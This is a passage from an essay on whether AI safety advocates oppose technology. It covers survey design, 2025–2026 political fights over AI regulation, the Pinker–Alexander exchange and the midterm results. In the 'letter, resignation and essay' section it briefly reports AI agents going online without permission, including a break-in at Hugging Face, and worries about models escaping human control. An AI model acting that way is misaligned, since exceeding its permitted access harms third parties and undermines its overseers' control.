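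A fair comparison also has to account for the researchers' demographics. *General attitudes toward AI* cites a 2017 European poll in which 67% of men and 54% of women viewed AI positively. At those rates, a population with equal numbers of men and women would be 60.5% positive, while a group that was 84% male, like AE Studio's sample, would be about 65% positive. Age, education and income could add to the gap. If safety researchers are more pro-technology than the public, part of the reason might be that many are young men with science degrees.

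The claim is plausible, given the field's origins and what its members have said and funded. It is much more plausible for technical researchers than for people who joined a protest group because they were worried about their jobs. But the surveys of safety researchers described here don't establish it, because none of them gave researchers and the public the same questions about technology in general.

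### A questionnaire that could settle it

The survey would need to ask both groups, in the same words, about technology's past and future effects on human life, and then about particular technologies such as nuclear power, genetically modified crops, new vaccines, self-driving cars and embryo editing. Each question should include a drawback, because almost everyone likes a vaccine with no side effects. It could ask, for instance, whether people would accept a new reactor or a block of flats within a mile of their home.

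The AI questions should come last, so that respondents give their other opinions before being reminded of the quarrel. For the same reason, the invitation should describe a survey about science and society. The survey would have to ask separately about options that AE Studio combined, such as a pause and a slowdown, or a voluntary agreement and a law. It should also ask respondents how likely they think an AI catastrophe is.

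Different explanations of the wish to slow AI predict different answers:

| Why people want AI slowed | Ordinary technologies | Research on making viruses more dangerous | AI as it exists today |
|---|---|---|---|
| They dislike technology in general | Less favourable than similar members of the public | Opposed | Less favourable |
| They fear any technology that could cause a global catastrophe | At least as favourable | Opposed | At least as favourable |
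| They fear only advanced AI | At least as favourable | No more opposed than others | At least as favourable |

People will have mixed motives, so the survey should also compare respondents who give the same estimate of the danger. One such group would be everyone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10%. If those who dislike nuclear reactors and genetically modified crops are much more likely to want a pause than those who like them, a general attitude to technology is influencing their views on AI. If both want a pause equally often, that attitude probably has no influence, or it matters only by changing how dangerous they think AI is.

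A survey comparing safety researchers with the public would have to recruit the researchers from staff lists and the bylines of safety papers, not through a link on a forum. It should report results separately for policy staff, company safety teams and protest groups. The public sample should include enough people similar to the researchers in age, sex, education and country for a fair comparison. AI researchers who don't work on safety would make a useful third group.

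If 60% of comparable members of the public and 70% of safety researchers said technology has made life better, a survey with 2,000 people in its public sample would need about 180 researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. That is feasible at the response rate of an earlier poll. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* describes two questions sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, of whom 44 (38%) replied. At that rate, 180 answers would require about 480 invitations. At Field's rate of 10%, they would require 1,800, which may be more alignment researchers than the organizers could find.

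A low response rate would also leave the views of people who didn't answer uncertain. The survey team could look for those views in public evidence, such as what these people wrote about nuclear power or medical regulation before the quarrel of 2023.

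## 2025 to 2026: the calls for a slowdown and the political reaction

In February 2025 JD Vance, the American vice president, told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. He suggested that calls for safety rules could be self-serving, and said that when a very large company asks for them, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He also said the AI future would be won by building, from power plants to chip factories, rather than by "hand-wringing about safety". A month later one of AI safety's main funders launched its $120 million fund to make building easier.

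David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, applied the same suspicion to Anthropic in October 2025. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, had published a speech called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", in which he described himself as an optimist about technology but compared advanced AI to a mysterious creature that its makers did not fully understand. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was spreading fear to achieve "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would suit the company.

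Andreessen's manifesto had treated worry about existential risk as part of a campaign against technology. Sacks's accusation was different, since a company that schemes to dominate the AI market presumably wants AI to exist. Critics made both accusations in 2026, often against the same people.

### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

In August 2025, Andreessen's firm had joined OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in backing Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a group that may spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It copied the approach of a cryptocurrency group, which had attacked candidates who wanted regulation and given money to friendly ones in both parties. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports that the network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its donors included Joe Lonsdale,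 the investor who had grouped AI safety with degrowth on his podcast.

A rival network, Public First, started a few months later. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated non-profit, on condition that none of it went towards elections. The two sides disagree about how strict the rules should be and who should make them. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, one main dispute is whether a national system should override state AI laws.

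Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind his state's AI safety law, who ran for Congress in 2026 and lost in June. By Sledge's count, the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that the industry's network, Leading the Future, spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million on his behalf. The side that spent nearly twice as much lost, so his defeat is poor evidence that either network could win a seat through spending.

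Leading the Future won its campaign against Bores, but so many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign that Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million to the group.

### A letter, a resignation and an essay

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies endorsed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted a way to control the speed of AI development, in case models escaped human control once AI began to develop itself. Over the next two months OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which their agents had gone online without permission, including the break-in at Hugging Face.

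On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and Texas Public Radio quotes him accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts had 173 million views within weeks. Four days after he resigned, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of their progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic promised to bring in outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed with Amodei.

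Most of the people calling for a slowdown build AI for a living, so the label "Luddite" fits them poorly. They were also asking for less than the headlines implied, because a company can support developing a way to slow AI down without promising to use it. Coxon's accusation was harsher, but it was about recklessness with AI specifically.

The Trump administration dismissed the calls for a slowdown. Trump wrote that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX", and the White House shared a Pentagon account's slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism". According to The Dossier, a newsletter that opposes the AI safety movement, Vance returned to his theme from Paris and suggested that the big companies' request for regulation might be a "Trojan horse". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that a slowdown would affect, called the warnings "made up".

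The administration was not fully united. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira links to reports of a rift over AI policy between Sacks and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles. He also links to a report that China had rejected Amodei's call to slow down, which strengthened the objection that America would be slowing down alone.

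### The case that safety advocates want control

The Dossier says the real dispute is over who will control AI. It argues that people who expect a catastrophe come to see open research and open models as unacceptable risks, so they want someone to decide who may build powerful AI. The obvious candidates, it says, are experts from their own circle in San Francisco. Like Andreessen, The Dossier predicts that the rules will protect large AI companies from smaller competitors. It also warns that because "safety" can mean so many things, the gatekeepers could start by preventing disasters and end by deciding which opinions a model may express. It compares this to how social media companies moderated posts during the pandemic.

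The Dossier grants that most people who warn about AI are sincere, and the argument doesn't depend on anyone lying. Vitalik Buterin, who is not an opponent of AI safety, shares the worry.

Arithmetic supports the point about small companies. If evaluations cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04% of it on them, while one with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%. There are also conflicts of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for much AI safety work, was an early investor in Anthropic, so he could profit from rules that favoured it.

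But a law can exempt small companies, as SB 1047 largely would have, and OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed that bill. OpenAI's president then helped fund a super PAC against strict regulation. This opposition is evidence against the theory that safety rules are a plot by the leading companies. The theory also doesn't explain why some people want everyone to stop. The Dossier claims that they would settle for putting their friends in charge, but it offers no evidence, and Yudkowsky's proposed moratorium made no exceptions.

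A slowdown could help or hurt the leading AI companies, depending on its form. If only Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down, their competitors would catch up. If a treaty froze every company at its present level, the leaders would keep their advantage while it lasted. Critics are therefore right to read the details of any plan that the leaders endorse.

Townhall's *An AI Researcher Predicts a Jobless Future and Total Welfare Dependence* (2026) adds that dystopia "helps sell the product", because a technology that could end the world sounds worth buying. Its example is Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic. Speaking for himself, Lin predicted that nearly everyone would become permanently unemployable, and he wanted AI research to slow to a quarter of its current pace. He also said people "should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI". Most companies boast about how powerful their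 models are without asking anyone to restrain them, so Lin's remarks would be an odd way to advertise.

Townhall also asks why open-source developers seem less worried. They may understand the risks better, but another possible reason is that people who fear powerful AI rarely choose to release it openly.

### Johnston's 10,000 tweets

Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that the campaign against AI safety is largely the work of the AI industry and its political allies. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and to identify dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety. He sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", or claiming that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. Each line of attack became much more common just after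 Coxon resigned.

Many of the most active accounts belonged to Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House or people close to them. This is good evidence that the industry joined the backlash enthusiastically, but much weaker evidence that the industry caused it. With 173 million views, a sudden rise in criticism after Coxon's resignation was to be expected whether or not the critics coordinated. Showing coordination would require evidence of payments, shared drafts or suspiciously similar wording.

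Johnston's data also can't show what share of ordinary critics had ties to the industry, because he chose accounts that were promoting the attacks. He names several prominent critics who had no such ties, including the conservative commentator Mike Adams and, on the left, Jim Stewartson, who dismisses fear of AI as industry hype. A similar search for tweets that praised Coxon would probably have found many people whose salaries come from AI safety donors. Johnston concedes that well-funded groups promote the warnings too.

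The two networks spent roughly equal amounts on the election itself. According to NDTV Profit, Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. But the industry's supporters also had other channels. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mostly to Republicans. Both sides have rich sponsors, which doesn't make either side's arguments wrong.

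### Alexander against Pinker

While Republicans and technology investors were attacking AI safety, two well-known defenders of progress disagreed publicly about the danger from AI. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Steven Pinker argued that reason and science had made life much better, and dismissed scenarios in which AI kills everyone. Scott Alexander, who thinks such a scenario quite likely, challenged him in September 2026 to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth, and wrote an open letter instead.

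IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news summary, reports that Pinker admitted in the letter that he had underestimated both the abilities of language models and the recklessness of the companies releasing them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and he recommends careful safety engineering backed by independent oversight, accountability and human control. But he thinks stories about an AI destroying humanity to make paperclips confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate.

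Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, writing that he had wanted a debate because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". He then answered Pinker's arguments in order. Pinker's first argument was that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can increase from animals to humans to superintelligence. Pinker had written that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

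Alexander answers that GPT-6 is obviously more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that they will surpass people at some point. He points out that Pinker has doubted further progress since 2019. In 2022, when models could not reliably add one trophy to two, Pinker guessed that making them larger wouldn't fix such failures, but GPT-4 did the sum easily. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no reason to expect it to level off just below human level.

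Alexander is right about the predictions, and they are a reason to discount Pinker's next one. But the lack of a reason to expect a limit below human ability doesn't give us a reason to expect one far above it. Alexander also observes that the models best at translation tend to be the best at sonnets and forecasting, as if they had a general intelligence like the one psychologists measure in people. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each generation of models has had more computing power and more data on almost every subject, so its abilities could improve together without having much in common. It also doesn't address Pinker's point about experiments, since even a brilliant chemist has to wait for a reaction to finish.

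On 23 November, Pinker (2026) responded at far greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He began with the forecast *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, and with Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which have ranged from one in five to one in three. He joked that 2027, the forecast's most likely year at publication, was only about six weeks away. This is a little unfair, because the passage he quotes has the AI killing people in mid-2030, so everyone being alive at the end of 2027 would not refute the forecast. Pinker does acknowledge that the forecasters' median dates were later. Four days later, he discussed his doubts on Michael Shermer's podcast. Shermer (2026) introduced the episode, in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, by asking where such precise-sounding odds come from.

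That question matters more to the disagreement than anyone's opinion of technology. Alexander wants an international agreement to slow AI down. At his lowest estimate of the danger, 20%, a five-year delay would be worth its approximate economic cost if it cut that danger by a third. Someone who considers extinction a fantasy couldn't justify the same delay, however highly he valued the future. Pinker would still want independent oversight, which is more than Leading the Future's donors have asked for.

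### What the midterm elections showed

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won control of Congress. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits voters' anger about data centres with helping the party in key races. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

Each side can cite election results in its favor. Leading the Future supported 48 candidates, and 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted only competitive races and found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve decided. Her count combines the two industries, so it doesn't measure AI money alone.

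The largest disappointment was in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, and she lost. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported also lost. But 2026 was a terrible year for Republicans in general, and several whom Public First had helped lost too. The results would look much the same if voters were punishing Trump's party and didn't care about AI.

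Exit polls suggest that many voters did care about AI. In one, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites another in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But people readily call an issue important when a pollster names it. Just before the election, HR NEWS noted that voters still didn't rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes.

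Candidates who win with Leading the Future's support may not do what its donors want. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI laws that its funders oppose. But the group may not need their loyalty, because it is much easier to block a federal law than to pass one. A bill must pass both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and survive any presidential veto.

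Many of the winning Democrats had little connection to AI safety. NDTV Profit reports that dozens of them ran on "anti-tech platforms", and that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. A researcher who loves technology might welcome these results and still feel uneasy about siding with people who oppose it.

### Ngo's two futures

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, foresaw some of this in 2023, when he described two ways the AI safety community might develop. In the first, it becomes the group that knows the most about the newest AI systems and attracts the best young researchers. It resembles early hacker culture, with people building things for fun and arguing about how they work. When the public demands regulation, the community can supply competent people to write it.

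In the second, AI safety becomes more like environmentalism. It reaches more people but drives away experts, and its members compete to be the most pessimistic. Some refuse to pay for ChatGPT because they don't want to contribute to the problem. Campaigners obstruct useful alignment research because it might also make AI more capable, just as environmentalists have obstructed nuclear power. The laws they win are full of loopholes because they care more about making a statement than about the details. Ngo said he was exaggerating and that he too would like AI to advance more slowly.

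One critic replied that the stories could just as easily have ended the other way. The hackers might make interesting progress too slowly to prevent a disaster, or even speed AI up, while the campaigners might build a coalition that wins national laws and billions of dollars for safety. Another critic, who had organised climate protests, was embarrassed by environmentalists' opposition to nuclear energy but thought they had done more good than harm by winning support for solar power.

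By the end of 2026 the community had grown in both of the directions Ngo described. Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had investigated the Hugging Face attack and testified to the Senate about AI agents, much as Ngo's first future required. PauseAI and similar groups were recruiting people with no technical background, but were still small. Transformer reports that a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. An AI-generated picture of it showed a dense crowd with a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS", while the real signs had slogans such as "IT'S SMART ENOUGH".

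### Allies who distrust technology

The fake banner was closer to most people's worries. Many voters first noticed the AI boom because of a data centre that might raise their electricity bills, and others fear for their jobs. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that studies corporate money in politics, told Sledge that companies had underestimated public anger at "AI systems that no one asked for". A safety researcher who shares Lin's prediction of permanent unemployment could sound like a trade unionist. Townhall objects that no earlier technology has permanently replaced human labour. But earlier technologies could not do the new jobs that people moved into, and Lin expects AI to do new jobs too.

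National conservatives have other concerns about AI. Texas Public Radio lists worries on the populist right about child safety, the power of technology companies, and threats to traditional and religious values. In an online argument about whether AI safety supporters should ally with national conservatives, one participant said the conservatives' complaints included addiction to social media, algorithms that suppress conservative ideas, and transhumanism as an affront to God. AI safety began among transhumanists, so an alliance would join people who fear that AI will prevent a glorious technological future with people who find that future repulsive.

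Some participants thought this didn't matter as long as both groups wanted to stop superintelligence. Others doubted that nationalists would ever support international control of computing power, and expected them to lose interest once chatbots gave answers they agreed with on cultural questions. The first worry is more serious, because a worldwide slowdown requires China's agreement and Bannon wants to cut China off from American AI. The second is hard to test in advance.

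Alliances like these make the anti-technology charge more accurate for the wider coalition, but not for alignment researchers. Critics who treat the two as one group will find more quotations each year to support the charge.

### Whether to build a broader movement

Alex McCoy, who organises left-wing support for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that Congress will legislate on AI whatever researchers do, and that if AI safety people stay out of mass politics, the law will reflect the concerns of those who took part. He told Transformer that AI safety people can't match the industry's money, so they need allies with votes. In a 2025 poll, the public ranked extinction last among its concerns about AI, so a movement devoted only to extinction would probably stay small. John Sherman, who campaigns about extinction, therefore wants to start with what already frightens people, such as their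 children's chatbots or the data centre behind the school.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks this could ruin AI safety's two main assets, its experts' credibility and the public's mild support for regulation. A coalition that tries to address everybody's grievances may drop extinction risk from its bill first. He also doubts that the measures that excite crowds are good policy. A city that bans data centres mostly sends them elsewhere, and the ban doesn't make the models that run in them safer.

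Another danger is that fast-growing movements can't check what all their supporters say. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to engage the public and parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after a clip surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to "burn them down", meaning the laboratories. He said he regretted the words. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. McCoy's side can answer that people who feel powerless are more dangerous when nobody offers them a peaceful way to act.

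Even the founders have moved towards McCoy's position. In February 2026, after years of treating public persuasion as a distraction, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hosted Bernie Sanders at their institute in Berkeley. The election offered some support for McCoy's position. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator who won easily in Georgia, used his victory speech to attack technology billionaires who build bunkers while warning that AI could cause extinction. But the speech could just as well show Leicht's fear coming true, with extinction reduced to a minor point in an argument about the rich.

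### A divided progress movement

Advocates of abundance and progress also disagreed about the slowdown, though the evidence is limited to what a few prominent people said and funded. Lonsdale and Scott Wiener both want America to build more. Lonsdale gave money to Leading the Future, while Wiener, who spent years legalising apartment buildings in California, won a seat in the House of Representatives with help from Public First.

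Tyler Cowen, who helped to found progress studies, was sceptical of the alarm. He asked why people who expect doom don't bet against the stock market, a question Shapira debated with the writer Robert Wright. The usual answer is that the winnings are worthless if everyone dies. A version of the argument based on interest rates is harder to dismiss, and Shapira discussed it under the heading "Where Cowen Has Me". People who expect to die soon, or to become extremely rich, have little reason to save. If many investors expected either, they would save less and borrow more, and long-term interest rates would rise. Fairly low rates therefore suggest that investors expect neither. That is some evidence against the warnings, but investors may know no more about superintelligence than anyone else.

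Data centres could divide the AI safety and abundance movements more sharply than any letter about frontier AI. The 43 cities that restricted data centres used the kind of local veto that the abundance movement opposes. If AI safety groups support these cities, they will be defending a power that their largest funder has spent a decade trying to weaken. An advocate of abundance could consistently support a national limit on training the most dangerous models while opposing every local ban. It would be much harder to consistently use local bans as a substitute for that limit while arguing that the same neighbours should have no say over apartments and power lines.
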